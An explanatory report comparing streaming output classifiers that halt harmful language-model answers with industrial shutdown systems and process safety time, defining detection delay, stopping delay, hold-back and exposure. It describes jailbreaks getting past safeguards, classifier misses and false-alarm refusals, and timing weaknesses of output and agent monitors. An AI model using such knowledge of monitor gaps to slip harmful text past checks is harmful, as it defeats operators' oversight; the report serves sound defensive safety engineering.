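# Streaming output classifiers and process safety time: whether harmful text is stopped soon enough

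## Streamed text, output classifiers and instrumented safety functions

A streaming classifier checks a language model's answer for harmful content while the model is still generating it, and can stop the answer partway through. Companies use these classifiers to block dangerous material, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, when users get around the model's training to refuse. Users see the text as it is generated, so stopping the answer withholds only the text that has not yet been sent. Engineers who design chemical plants and refineries face a similar problem. They require an automatic shutdown to finish within the process safety time, which is the time from a failure to the hazardous event it would cause without the shutdown.

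### Tokens and streaming

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A common English word is usually one token and a rare word several, with about four tokens to every three words on average. To answer a prompt, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end. Software that checks the answer before then can examine only the tokens generated so far.

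The company running a model can send the whole answer once it is finished or send each piece as the model generates it. Other companies use OpenAI's programming interface to build its models into their products. By default, the server generates the entire output before returning it in a single response, according to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*. A developer who switches on streaming instead receives a series of small messages, each containing the newest bit of text, and can display them immediately. In chat products, users see the answer appear as if someone were typing it.

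Products stream text because people dislike waiting. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, collected about 12,700 harmful answers to harmful prompts, with an average length of about 416 words, or roughly 550 tokens. A model that writes 80 tokens a second needs about seven seconds for an answer of that length, and about a minute for 5,000 tokens of code. Streaming lets the user start reading right away instead of looking at an empty screen until the answer is finished.

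Eighty tokens a second is a realistic round number for a leading model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, reports 103 tokens a second for Anthropic's strongest public model of November 2026. Its page on *Claude Fable 5.1* reports 62.2 for the September release. These speeds exclude the wait before the answer begins, which is almost four minutes for Fable 5.2 at its highest setting.

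A safeguard with a fixed delay lets more text through on a faster model. At 80 tokens a second, a model produces 20 tokens, or about 15 words, in a quarter of a second. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed HyperNova 60B at 436 tokens a second in July 2026. At that speed, a model produces 109 tokens in a quarter of a second, enough for a short paragraph.

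### Output classifiers

An output classifier takes the main model's text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The operator of the service sets a threshold. A score above it raises an alarm, and the system blocks the answer.

What counts as harmful depends on the operator's rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which the rules are a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model generate example conversations from the list and trained two classifiers on them, one for the user's input and one for the model's output.

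Any classifier of this kind produces both missed harms, where a harmful answer scores below the threshold and goes through, and false alarms, where a harmless answer scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so the operator has to choose a balance. Li and colleagues argue that the service provider should make this choice, since a service for children and a tool for chemists can reasonably use different thresholds.

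Because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, even a low false alarm rate produces many needless refusals. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. They also raised the share of jailbreaks the model refused from 14% to more than 95%. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the few per cent that still got through are the missed harms.

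How much a false alarm harms the user also depends on what the system does next. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 with a setting that hands flagged requests to another Anthropic model instead of ending the exchange, and that other model wrote about 4% of the output. With this setting, a user whose innocent question is flagged still gets an answer, though from a different model.

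A classifier can read the answer after the model has finished it, which Li and colleagues call full detection, or while the model is still generating it, which they call partial detection.

Full detection gives the classifier the most information, since it sees the whole answer. However, the operator must either stream the answer and withdraw it if it fails the check, by which time the user may have read and copied it, or hold the answer until the check is finished and give up streaming. For example, developers can request OpenAI's moderation scores together with an answer, but the scores arrive only after the full output is available, and the streamed pieces do not include them.

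OpenAI also publishes Guardrails, a software package that adds checks around a model. *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page in its documentation, describes two settings that developers can choose between. The default completes every check before the user sees anything, and OpenAI recommends it for products that need high assurance or have to comply with regulations. The streaming setting sends text to the user immediately while the output checks run alongside, and OpenAI warns that offending content "may briefly appear" before a check triggers. The harm this does depends on the content. An insult that vanishes after a second does little damage, but a user can keep a screenshot of a chemical procedure, and a program that receives the text may already have stored it.

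In partial detection, a streaming classifier scores the unfinished answer repeatedly, and an alarm ends the answer midway. This is meant to preserve both streaming and protection. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the output classifier produces a new score at every token, and the system stops the stream when a score passes the threshold. Almost all answers are harmless, and these still stream to the user as before.

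A streaming classifier has less information to work with than one that checks the finished answer. An answer that begins "The safest way to mix bleach and ammonia is" may continue with instructions for producing a poisonous gas, or with the words "not to mix them". OpenAI warns developers that partial text may be harder to evaluate. Some products run a classifier built for finished answers on each fragment. Li and colleagues criticised this practice because such a classifier becomes more accurate as it receives more text, so it tends to stop a harmful answer late. Newer classifiers are trained on unfinished text from the start.

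### Safety instrumented functions

Process industries such as chemicals, oil and gas, paper and pharmaceuticals protect their plants with automatic shutdowns of a fairly standard design. A distillation column, for example, is a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling them, and it can rupture if the pressure inside gets too high.

Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training* works through the protection of such a column. Three instruments measure the pressure. When at least two of them show a dangerously high value, a controller signals two valves to close. Closing either valve is enough to shut off the heater that keeps the column boiling. Engineers call this arrangement a safety instrumented function, an automatic protective action carried out by a sensor (here, the pressure instruments), a logic solver (the controller) and a final element (the valves).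 Separate equipment normally holds the pressure where the operators want it, and the safety function acts when that equipment has failed to do so.

The main international standard for these systems is IEC 61511, whose current edition the International Electrotechnical Commission published as *Functional safety* (2016). Its requirements cover everything needed to carry out the function, from the sensors to the final element, because even excellent pressure instruments on the column can't protect the people nearby if the valve sticks.

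Every safety instrumented function will sometimes fail when it is needed. Engineers call the chance of this the probability of failure on demand, or PFD. A function with a PFD of 0.01 fails on average once in every hundred times it is needed. The industry sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers a PFD between 0.1 and 0.01, and each further level lowers both limits by a factor of ten.

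A safety function must also act in time. The standard defines safety integrity as the ability of the system to perform its function "as and when required", a definition the engineer Ed Marszal discusses in a podcast by the safety consultancy Kenexis. According to a note to the definition, this ability includes both the likelihood that the system acts and the response itself, such as closing a particular valve within a particular period of time. A valve that closes reliably but too late to stop the column from bursting does not meet the definition.

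### Layers of protection

Plants rarely rely on one safeguard. The column also has a relief valve, a spring-loaded device that vents the contents when the pressure gets too high. Each such safeguard is a protection layer, and engineers usually use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to work out how much protection several layers give together. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the standard text on the method appeared in 2001, after participants at a 1997 conference on risk analysis agreed that someone should write one.

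LOPA begins with an initiating event, the failure that could lead to an accident, and an estimate of how often it happens. The analyst multiplies that frequency by the PFD of each protection layer, because the accident happens only if every layer fails. The analyst then compares the result with the frequency the company considers tolerable. If the result is too high, the plant needs more protection. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes how to convert the remaining gap into a PFD that a safety instrumented system could be built to meet.

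In Purdue University's example, the ordinary pressure control fails about once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year. The relief valve has a PFD of 0.01. With the relief valve alone, the column would rupture 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times per year, or once in a thousand years. The target is once in a hundred thousand years, so the plant needs another factor of 100, and the automatic heater shutdown has to supply it with a PFD of 0.01:

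0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. If the same cause could disable both the relief valve and the heater shutdown, the second layer would add no protection when that cause was present, and the true accident rate would be higher than the calculated one. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* therefore defines such a layer as one that can prevent the accident without being affected by the initiating event or any other layer. Purdue's training material adds that a creditable layer must reduce risk at least tenfold, be designed for the specific hazard, and be open to audit. Staff training and routine maintenance earn no credit of their own.

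### The two side by side

Sharma and colleagues compare their language model safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident research. Every slice has holes, and safety depends on the holes not lining up. The parts of a streaming classifier also correspond fairly closely to those of a safety instrumented function.

| | Distillation column | Streamed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Instruments that measure pressure | Classifier that scores the unfinished answer |
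| Logic solver | Controller that compares the pressure with a limit | Software that compares the score with a threshold |
| Final element | Valves that shut off the heater | Software that halts the stream |
| Event to prevent | Rupture of the column | The user receives enough harmful text to do harm |

The comparison fits less well for what the sensor measures. High pressure is a warning that injures nobody while the column holds, and engineers can set the limit well below the pressure at which the steel fails. A classifier's score often rises because harmful words have already appeared in the answer, and if the answer is streamed, some of them may be on the user's screen by the time the classifier raises an alarm.

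The share of harmful answers a classifier misses cannot be used as a PFD in a LOPA calculation like the one above, because it does not show whether the classifier stopped the other answers in time. A test that records each harmful answer only as caught or missed counts an alarm on the last line of a bomb recipe as a catch. A plant engineer would record the same event as a failure on demand, because the protective action came after the accident. A streaming classifier can be credited as a protection layer only for the answers it stops before the harm is done.

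## Process safety time in industrial plants

Designers of the heater shutdown on the distillation column need to know how many seconds it has to close its valves before the column bursts. Process safety time is meant to be that figure. Engineers largely agree on when it ends but not on when it begins, so a shutdown that looks fast enough under one definition can be far too slow under another.

### The definitions in the standards

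IEC 61511 defines process safety time as the period between a failure in the process or its ordinary control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety instrumented function does not act. For the column, it runs from when the pressure control fails to when the column ruptures. According to a note to the definition, which Ed Marszal reads out in the Kenexis podcast, process safety time is a property of the process only. Fitting a faster valve therefore doesn't change it, though using a bigger vessel might, because a bigger vessel takes longer to heat up.

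The standard then requires engineers to specify how quickly each function must respond to bring the process to a safe state within that time. For some heaters, a safe state only requires cutting the steam to a tenth of its normal flow within a minute, while others need a tight shut-off within seconds.

IEC 61511 is the process industry's version of a more general standard, IEC 61508, which manufacturers of safety equipment also follow. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, quotes the IEC 61508 definition. Under that definition, process safety time starts at the same failure but ends at "the time by which action has to be completed" to prevent the hazardous event. That moment can come well before the event, because conditions in the plant keep changing for a while after the valves close. If the column would burst 60 seconds after the failure, and hot metal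 and liquid would keep the pressure rising for 10 seconds after the heater goes off, the valves have to be shut within 50 seconds of the failure.

Under the note in IEC 61511, designers should allow for any lag in the process, such as the time a vessel takes to cool. This rules out a shutdown that finishes at second 59, which the main sentence alone could seem to permit. According to the IEC, definitions in the two standards have the same technical meaning unless IEC 61511 states otherwise.

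EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, gives a shorter definition and adds that the safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. A column may take ten minutes to reach a dangerous pressure after one kind of failure and one minute after another, so a shutdown that has to protect against both must work within one minute.

Car makers work with a similar quantity, which their standard ISO 26262 calls the fault tolerant time interval.

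### When to start counting

Both IEC definitions measure process safety time from the initial failure. In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal, who sits on the IEC 61511 committee, explains why this is awkward for anyone choosing equipment. In his example, a chemical reactor overheats after its coolant pump fails. Momentum keeps the coolant flowing briefly, then heat builds up and the temperature rises past its normal range to the trip point, the setting at which the safety function acts. Several minutes may pass before then, and the safety function cannot use any of them because it has nothing to react to.

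Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, likewise considers process safety time on its own "not particularly useful" for design. Gould works for the engineering contractor Fluor, and his article in the trade magazine PTQ (2025) divides the period in two:

process safety time = time to trip + available response time

The available response time runs from the trip point to the failure, or to the most extreme conditions the designers permit. Engineers typically use the equipment's design limit as the end point, which is somewhat conservative. Manufacturers test many vessels at pressures above that limit, so a vessel that slightly exceeds it may leak or suffer no damage.

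Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, keeps the term process safety time but uses it only for the second part, from the trip point to the harm, because it may be impossible to say when the initiating event happened. If deposits clog a cooler over several weeks, for example, there is no obvious moment to start timing from.

The IEC 61511 committee has been working on a separate term, "maximum equipment response time", for the time the equipment actually has to respond. Marszal says on the Kenexis podcast that this period starts even later. A temperature sensor usually sits in a thermowell, a metal tube that shields it from the reactor's contents, and the tube has to warm up before the sensor can register the change. The period starts when the temperature inside the tube reaches the trip point. In January 2025, Marszal said that the next edition of the standard would use the new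 term in its response-time requirement. The committee intended to keep "process safety time" as well because so many people use it.

The readings can give very different numbers for the same accident. Suppose the coolant pump fails at second 0 and the reactor reaches its trip temperature at second 180. The inside of the thermowell reaches that temperature at second 200, and the reactor bursts at second 240. The emergency action takes effect 10 seconds after it is complete.

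| Reading | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Pump fails | Reactor bursts | 240 s |
| IEC 61508 | Pump fails | Last moment at which a completed action still prevents the burst | 230 s |
| Dearden; available response time in PTQ | Reactor reaches trip temperature | Reactor bursts | 60 s |
| Maximum equipment response time (Kenexis) | Thermowell reaches trip temperature | Reactor bursts | 40 s |

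Someone who sees "process safety time: 240 seconds" on a data sheet could order a valve that takes 100 seconds to close, believing that was fast enough, but the reactor would burst before the valve was half closed.

The 60 and 40 seconds are consistent because they account for the thermowell's 20-second delay differently. PTQ counts the delay as part of the response time, so the sensor takes up 20 of the 60 seconds. The other calculation starts counting after the delay, which leaves 40 seconds. Combining the 60 seconds from PTQ with the one-second sensor time from the other calculation would overstate the time available for the valve by almost 20 seconds.

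The later starting points are more useful for choosing a valve because they exclude time that the safety function cannot use. The longer measurement still matters for the plant as a whole. For example, an alarm usually sounds before the trip point and gives an operator a chance to correct the problem by hand.

Engineers also have some control over the time available because they choose the trip point. In the reactor, a lower trip temperature would start the shutdown earlier, but ordinary fluctuations would trigger it more often. Analog Devices describes a similar choice for a robot that works without a cage and has to stop before an approaching person reaches it. Machine safety standards generally assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs half a second to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the scanner has to detect them at least that far away. Extending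 the scanned area gives the robot more time, but it will also stop for people who are only passing by.

Needless shutdowns can be costly. Gould's article describes a steam system at a British refinery, where sprayed water cools the steam before it enters older pipework designed for at most 280 °C. If the spray fails, a safety function shuts off the steam. The refinery wanted to avoid shutting it off unnecessarily, because losing steam could set off a cascade of other shutdowns. Gould simulated the system and found that a time-delayed trip with two set points gave the ordinary controls a chance to recover from milder failures without making the protection less reliable. The engineers could use this delay because they knew accurately how much time was available.

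### Adding up the response time

Response time runs from the dangerous reading to the completed action. In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal says his firm allows 10 seconds by default: one for the sensor, one for the logic solver and eight for the valve. A second each is generous for modern sensors and logic solvers, which typically need only 100 to 300 milliseconds. Valves are slower and close at roughly one inch of diameter per second. A six-inch valve takes about six seconds, but a 30-inch valve may need 30, which brings the total to 32. The engineers then have to check whether that is fast enough for the particular process. Even 10 seconds is too slow for a compressor that is spinning too fast, which needs a shutdown within a second or two.

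Marszal insists on a separate time limit for each component. The company supplying the valve needs to know how many seconds the valve can take, which it can't work out from a 20-second limit for the whole function.

A valve is not always the slowest part, judging by the typical response times listed in PTQ:

| Component | Typical response time |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor mounted directly on the equipment | 0.5 to 1 s |
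| Pressure sensor connected through a thin fluid-filled tube | Up to 10 to 25 s |
| Thermowell | 5 to 40 s |
| Shutdown valve | 0.5 to 2 s per inch of valve size |
| Motor running down after the power is cut | Several seconds to minutes |

With a slow thermowell, a designer could pay for a much faster valve and hardly improve the total.

The total response time has to be calculated from worst cases, not averages. Analog Devices points out that designers of safety networks add up the longest guaranteed time for each part, and that the relevant standard accepts measurements only as a plausibility check on the calculated worst case. A shutdown that takes six seconds in a test could take nine under worse conditions. For anything that happens periodically, the full interval has to be counted. A safety system that checks itself for faults every 10 seconds may fail just after a check and not discover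 the fault until the next one, so its designers add the whole 10 seconds to the time the system needs to react. The result must be shorter than the process safety time.

### Allowing for wear

A shutdown that is fast enough when installed may be too slow years later. Deposits make valves stick, seals wear out, and dirt on a sensor delays its readings. Dearden separates this gradual slowing from random breakdowns, which engineers already account for in the probability of failure on demand. He wants the design to allow for the slowing expected over the mission time, which is how long the equipment runs before someone restores it to as-new condition.

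In his linear model, a component's response time R at the end of the mission is

R = T × (1 + G × M / 100)

where T is the response time when new, G is the growth in per cent per year and M is the mission time in years. If each year's slowing compounds, R = T × e^(G × M / 100) applies instead. For small growth rates the two models give almost the same result. The design then has to satisfy

R(sensor) + R(logic solver) + R(final element) < PST − PTD

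Here PST is the process safety time measured from the trip point, and PTD is the potential trip delay, which allows for tolerance in the trip setting. For example, if an instrument reads slightly low, the pressure is already above the intended trip point when the shutdown starts.

For example, a plant might have a process safety time of 60 seconds, a potential trip delay of 5 seconds and a mission of ten years, with linear growth.

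| Component | When new | Growth per year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 5 s | 2% | 6 s |
| Logic solver | 1 s | 0.5% | 1.05 s |
| Valve | 20 s | 2% | 24 s |
| Total | 26 s | | 31.05 s |

The limit is 60 − 5 = 55 seconds, so the function passes with almost 24 seconds to spare. If the 60 seconds had been counted from the initial failure, and the process took 35 of them to reach the trip point, only 25 seconds would remain and the function would be too slow even when new.

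Many engineers use a simpler rule of thumb: the response time should be less than 50% of the process safety time. The function in the example passes when new, since 26 seconds is under 30. Its response time rises above 30 seconds as it ages, but this does no harm because it is still well below the process safety time.

Dearden objects that the rule ignores the mission time and the type of equipment. Keeping half the time in reserve allows the response time to double. Over ten years, that is linear growth of 10% a year, or about 7% compounded. He finds these rates "disconcertingly high" and would question the design of any function expected to slow down that much. He suggests 0.5% a year for parts that should hardly slow at all, such as logic solvers, and 2% for sensors and valves in clean service. He keeps the high rates as a starting assumption for equipment prone to deposits or corrosion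 when there is no better data.

The rule can reject a function that would stay fast enough, or approve one that becomes too slow. If the valve in the example took 34 seconds instead of 20, the function would need 40 seconds when new and fail the 50% test, yet after ten years it would need 47.85 seconds and still be in time. If instead the original sensor and valve handle a liquid that leaves deposits, slow down by 10% a year and stay in service for 20 years, both response times triple. The total then rises from 26 seconds to about 76, which is 16 seconds after the reactor would have burst.

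Marszal also rejects the rule. In the Kenexis podcast, he links it to the Nyquist sampling theorem, which concerns how often to measure a signal, and says the function only has to be faster than the maximum equipment response time.

Dearden's method also has a weakness, which is that it depends on growth rates that engineers often have to guess. He acknowledges this and offers his figures "for want of anything better". He recommends measuring the real response time at installation and again at growing intervals, for example after three, six and twelve months. If a component slows down faster than expected, the company can repair it, replace it sooner or change the design. Engineers who apply the 50% rule also make an assumption about wear, but they never write it down, so they have nothing to compare the measurements with.

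### Protection that comes too late

In a layer of protection analysis, the probability of failure on demand usually comes from data on how often components break down. These data do not show whether a working valve closes in time, so someone has to check this separately. *Impacts of Process Safety Time on Layer of Protection Analysis* (Barnard and Creel, 2015), by two engineers at the consultancy aeSolutions, says that a layer can be credited only if it responds quickly enough to stop the hazard it was designed to prevent. The paper notes that this seems obvious, but that engineers often postpone the timing estimates or overlook them altogether.

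A layer that always acts too late earns no credit. In Purdue University's example, the distillation column ruptures once in a hundred thousand years if the relief valve and the heater shutdown each fail once in every hundred demands. If the shutdown finishes only after the column has burst, its effective probability of failure is 1, however well maintained it is:

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001 per year

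The column now ruptures once in a thousand years, a hundred times as often as the company considers tolerable. Closing the valves late might still reduce the amount of liquid that escapes and burns, which would be a reason to credit the shutdown with limiting the damage. The calculation above covers only whether the shutdown prevents the rupture.

When the layers measure different things, it can be hard to spot that one of them would act too late. For example, if a safety function that measures liquid level is the backup for one that measures pressure, the pressure in the vessel may already have passed its limit by the time the level is high enough to trigger the backup. An operator responding to an alarm must also act in time, and noticing the alarm, working out the cause and reaching the right valve all take time.

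Sometimes a layer is fast enough for most accidents but not all. Suppose that in 5% of cases the pressure in the column rises too quickly for the heater shutdown, and that the shutdown fails in 1% of the others. Its overall probability of failing to prevent the rupture is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

This is about six times the 0.01 in the original analysis. More reliable parts would barely help, because even a shutdown system that never broke down would act too late in 5% of cases unless the engineers made it faster or set it to trip earlier.

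## Defining the time limit for generated text

A streaming classifier acts in time if it stops an answer before the user has received enough harmful text to do harm. Checking this requires two numbers, the amount of harmful text that reaches the user and the amount that is enough to do harm. Plant engineers have standards for setting such limits, but no standard exists for setting them for streamed text. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, found that the AI community had done "little work" to adapt the methods of system safety engineering.

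The closest attempts to define such a limit concern AI agents, models that carry out actions such as running programs. ANNIE's *Functional-Safety Framing*, a software vendor's documentation, sorts safeguards for agents by the categories of a machinery standard. It compares a moderator that checks output afterwards to a machine with a periodic safety check, where an accident can happen between checks. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a monitor for agents and scores it much as a plant engineer would. The monitor has to intervene at or before the harmful step, and an intervention after the last preventable action "receives no prevention credit".

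Neither source sets a time limit for text that a user reads as it appears. This report adapts the industrial requirement to that case in the definitions below, which are not an established method.

### Onset, alarm and exposure

Suppose a user has tricked a model into explaining how to make a poison. The model writes 80 tokens a second and begins with a harmless introduction of 120 tokens, so the onset of the harmful part is at token 120. The classifier has to process some of the harmful part before its score passes the threshold, and it raises the alarm when the model has reached token 150. The detection delay, which is the number of tokens between the onset and the alarm, is 150 − 120 = 30.

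Text keeps reaching the user after the alarm because the system needs time to halt the stream. If this stopping delay is 250 milliseconds, the user receives another 80 × 0.25 = 20 tokens at 80 tokens per second. The last token to reach the user is token 170, so the user receives 50 tokens of the harmful part, or about 38 words.

Those 50 tokens are the exposure, the amount of harmful content the user receives before the text stops. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the same quantity for video, measured in frames.

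Exposure includes all the text a user has received, whether or not they have read it. At 80 tokens a second, a model writes about 60 words a second, while most people read about four. A user may still be reading the introduction when the stream stops, but the harmful words are already on their device.

The classifier also takes time to calculate each score. If the score for token 145 is ready only when the model has reached token 150, the alarm comes at token 150, and the five extra tokens count as detection delay. Leaving them out would make the safeguard look faster than it is, just as leaving out the thermowell's lag would in a chemical reactor.

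### Hold-back

An operator can reduce exposure without a faster classifier by delaying the text shown to the user. The hold-back is text that the model has generated but the system has not yet shown. With a fixed hold-back of 40 tokens, the user has seen only 110 tokens when the alarm comes at token 150. Another 20 reach the user while the stream is stopping, which takes them to token 130, ten tokens into the harmful part. The system must then delete the 40 tokens it still holds, or the user will receive all 50 harmful tokens.

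| Hold-back | Last token the user receives | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 50 tokens |
| 40 tokens | 130 | 10 tokens |
| 50 tokens | 120 | None |

In general,

exposure = detection delay + stopping delay − hold-back

and the exposure is zero if the result is negative.

This formula counts everything after the onset as harmful, so it overstates the exposure if the answer returns to harmless content. The difference was modest in the videos Cao and colleagues studied, where counting every frame after the onset gave a total 15.7% higher than counting only the harmful frames.

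Some systems release text once it has passed a check instead of after a fixed lag. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a buffer to collect the model's output into sentences and shows each sentence only after a classifier has approved it. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before release.

Checking text before release removes the stopping delay, because the system doesn't send the token that triggered the alarm, but it leaves most of the detection delay. In the poison example, a token-by-token check would withhold token 150, but the 29 harmful tokens before it would already have passed the check and reached the user. The check prevents exposure only if the classifier detects the harm in the first piece of text that contains it.

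### The condition

The tolerable exposure is the largest exposure at which the harm still counts as prevented. It depends heavily on the type of harm, since a password is useful to a thief after a few tokens and a long laboratory procedure may not be. Given a figure for it, the industrial requirement becomes:

worst-case exposure ≤ tolerable exposure

Written out and rearranged, this is

detection delay + stopping delay ≤ tolerable exposure + hold-back

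The left side of the inequality is the response time and the right side is the time available, both in tokens. The inequality has the same form as the one Dearden gives for plants. The detection delay comes from the classifier and its threshold, and the stopping delay comes from the software that halts the stream. Hold-back increases the time available without speeding up detection or stopping, as a bigger vessel does in a plant.

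If the tolerable exposure in the poison example is 20 tokens, the system fails without hold-back because 30 + 20 = 50 tokens, which is more than 20. With a hold-back of 40 tokens, it passes because 50 is less than 20 + 40 = 60.

As in a plant, the worst case determines whether the response is fast enough. A classifier might usually raise the alarm 30 tokens after the onset but take 200 tokens on one harmful answer in fifty. On that answer, a hold-back of 40 tokens leaves an exposure of 200 + 20 − 40 = 180 tokens, nine times the tolerable amount.

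Nobody can state a classifier's longest detection delay, as a manufacturer can state the longest closing time of a working valve, because some harmful answers never raise an alarm. The operator can instead calculate the longest delay the design can tolerate and count any later alarm as a miss. With a tolerable exposure of 20 tokens, a hold-back of 40 and a stopping delay of 20, the limit is 20 + 40 − 20 = 40 tokens after the onset.

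### Placing the onset

All of this assumes that someone can identify the token where the harmful part begins, which is often hard. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give the example "To build a bomb, first you must". These words contain no instructions, but the next ones probably will. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes another output classifier, gives the example "Sure, here is the recipe", which is harmful or harmless depending on what the user asked for.

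Kavumba and colleagues tested their classifier on 813 harmful answers in which the harmful part was marked only at the sentence level. Harmful sentences tend to open with neutral words, so the researchers counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. This is reasonable for comparing classifiers but too lenient for a safety limit. If the sentence is 25 tokens long and the alarm comes on the last token, the user may receive the whole sentence plus the text that arrives during the stopping delay.

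Someone checking the condition should use the earliest onset that a careful reader could defend. If readers of the poison answer placed the onset anywhere from token 110 to token 130, the exposure without hold-back would be 40 to 60 tokens, and the safe figure would be 60.

### Why count tokens instead of seconds

Plant engineers measure the time limit in seconds, but they often calculate it from something else. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start from the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit and divide it by the rate at which the process moves:

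process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm setting) / rate of change

One compressor in the study has an alarm at 80 °C and a limit of 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 2 °C a second, there would be 40 / 2 = 20 seconds to act. The equipment and its settings fix the 40 °C margin, but the time to act depends on how fast the temperature rises.

For generated text, the tolerable exposure corresponds to the 40 degrees and the model's speed to the heating rate. A tolerable exposure of 40 tokens allows half a second at 80 tokens a second, but less than a tenth of a second on the fastest model mentioned earlier, which writes 436 tokens a second. The user receives the same words in both cases and could do the same harm with them, so one limit in tokens works for both models, while a limit in seconds has to be set separately for each.

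The detection delay should also be measured in tokens, because a classifier detects harm from the text it has processed. If it needs 30 tokens of a poison recipe to classify it confidently as harmful, it needs all 30 whether the model generates them in a third of a second or in three seconds.

A monitor that measures time in seconds can respond differently to the same errors depending on how quickly they occur. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 recorded runs of an agent repairing software and varied the pause between its actions. One monitor kept a score that rose with every error and faded with a half-life of 150 seconds. Without pauses, the score passed the alarm threshold and stayed above it almost continuously in all 20 runs. With pauses of a minute or longer, it never reached the threshold, although the errors were the same. A monitor whose score faded by a fixed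 amount per action raised its alarms at the same points regardless of the pauses. Modgil studied actions, not tokens, but a text classifier that averaged its scores over the last two seconds would have the same weakness, because two seconds could contain 100 tokens when the server is busy and 300 when it is not.

Only the stopping delay is naturally measured in seconds, because it depends on networks and servers. The operator should convert it to tokens using the highest speed the model can reach. At 436 tokens a second, the model generates 109 tokens during a 250-millisecond stopping delay, compared with 20 on the slower model. With a detection delay of 30 tokens, total exposure on the faster model would be 139 tokens, and a hold-back of 50 would still leave 89 exposed. If an operator tested the system on the slower model and then switched to the faster one, the safeguard would no longer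 meet its limit, even though the classifier had not changed.

Tokens are an imperfect unit because each family of models splits text differently. The same sentence may be 20 tokens in one and 23 in another. Kavumba and colleagues therefore converted the results of all their classifiers to the token positions of a single model family. An operator who changes models can do the same, or state the tolerable exposure as a number of words.

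### Two events and two clocks

A process safety time always ends at a particular hazardous event. For harmful text there are two candidates, and they lie very far apart.

The earlier one is disclosure, when the user has received more than the tolerable exposure. The time limit for disclosure starts at the onset and is usually less than a second. In the poison example, with a tolerable exposure of 20 tokens, it ends at token 140, a quarter of a second after the onset. Without hold-back, the text stops at token 170, 30 tokens too late.

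The other event is the harmful act, such as poisoning someone. The action clock starts at the same moment but may run for weeks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep the risk of large-scale misuse low. It defines a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause such harm. An attempt that long leaves time for slower measures. The paper's hypothetical developer logs the answers its classifiers block, suspends users who keep making suspicious requests, and bans them if they continue. In the most serious cases, a person reviews the logs and reports the user to the authorities.

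| | Disclosure | Harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| The clock ends when | The user has received more than the tolerable exposure | Someone uses the text to do harm |
| Typical length | Under a second | Days to months |
| What can still act in time | Hold-back, a very fast stop | Suspension, ban, report to the authorities |
| The stop at token 170 is | 30 tokens late | Weeks early |

People can respond only within the longer time limit. Akintoye and Harrow faced the same constraint at a plant that makes xylene, a chemical used in plastics. EEMUA recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. In the three scenarios Akintoye and Harrow simulated, the equipment would have reached its limit much sooner, so they could not count the alarm and the operator as a protection layer. A human moderator likewise cannot read an alarm and stop a stream within a quarter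 of a second, but can easily review an account the same afternoon.

The choice of event also determines what kind of safeguard an account ban is. Plant engineers distinguish layers that prevent an accident from layers that limit the damage afterwards, such as the emergency services. A ban comes after disclosure, so it can only limit the damage if disclosure is the accident, but it may prevent the accident if the accident is the poisoning.

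Setting the time limit at the harmful act doesn't mean that every stop before the act is soon enough. Even weeks beforehand, a stop counts as prevention only if it withholds something the user still needs. If making a poison takes thirty answers and the system cuts off the third, the stop and the ban that follows may well save a life, even though 50 harmful tokens got out. If those 50 tokens contain the whole method, the ban withholds nothing the user needs, and only a report to the police could still help.

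Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests. They also consider how quickly a developer must repair its safeguards. In their example, someone finds a jailbreak that works for every question, and the risk passes the developer's limit three months later. The developer has promised to fix such problems within a month, which is soon enough. The one month is arbitrary, and the three months come from a simulation with illustrative settings. A month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

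For some content, the two events happen together. An insult does its harm when the user reads it. If an agent runs a command as soon as it has written it, the harm follows within moments of the last token, which is why *StepSafe* has to check each action before the agent carries it out. In these cases there is no later chance to prevent the harm, so only the disclosure clock matters.

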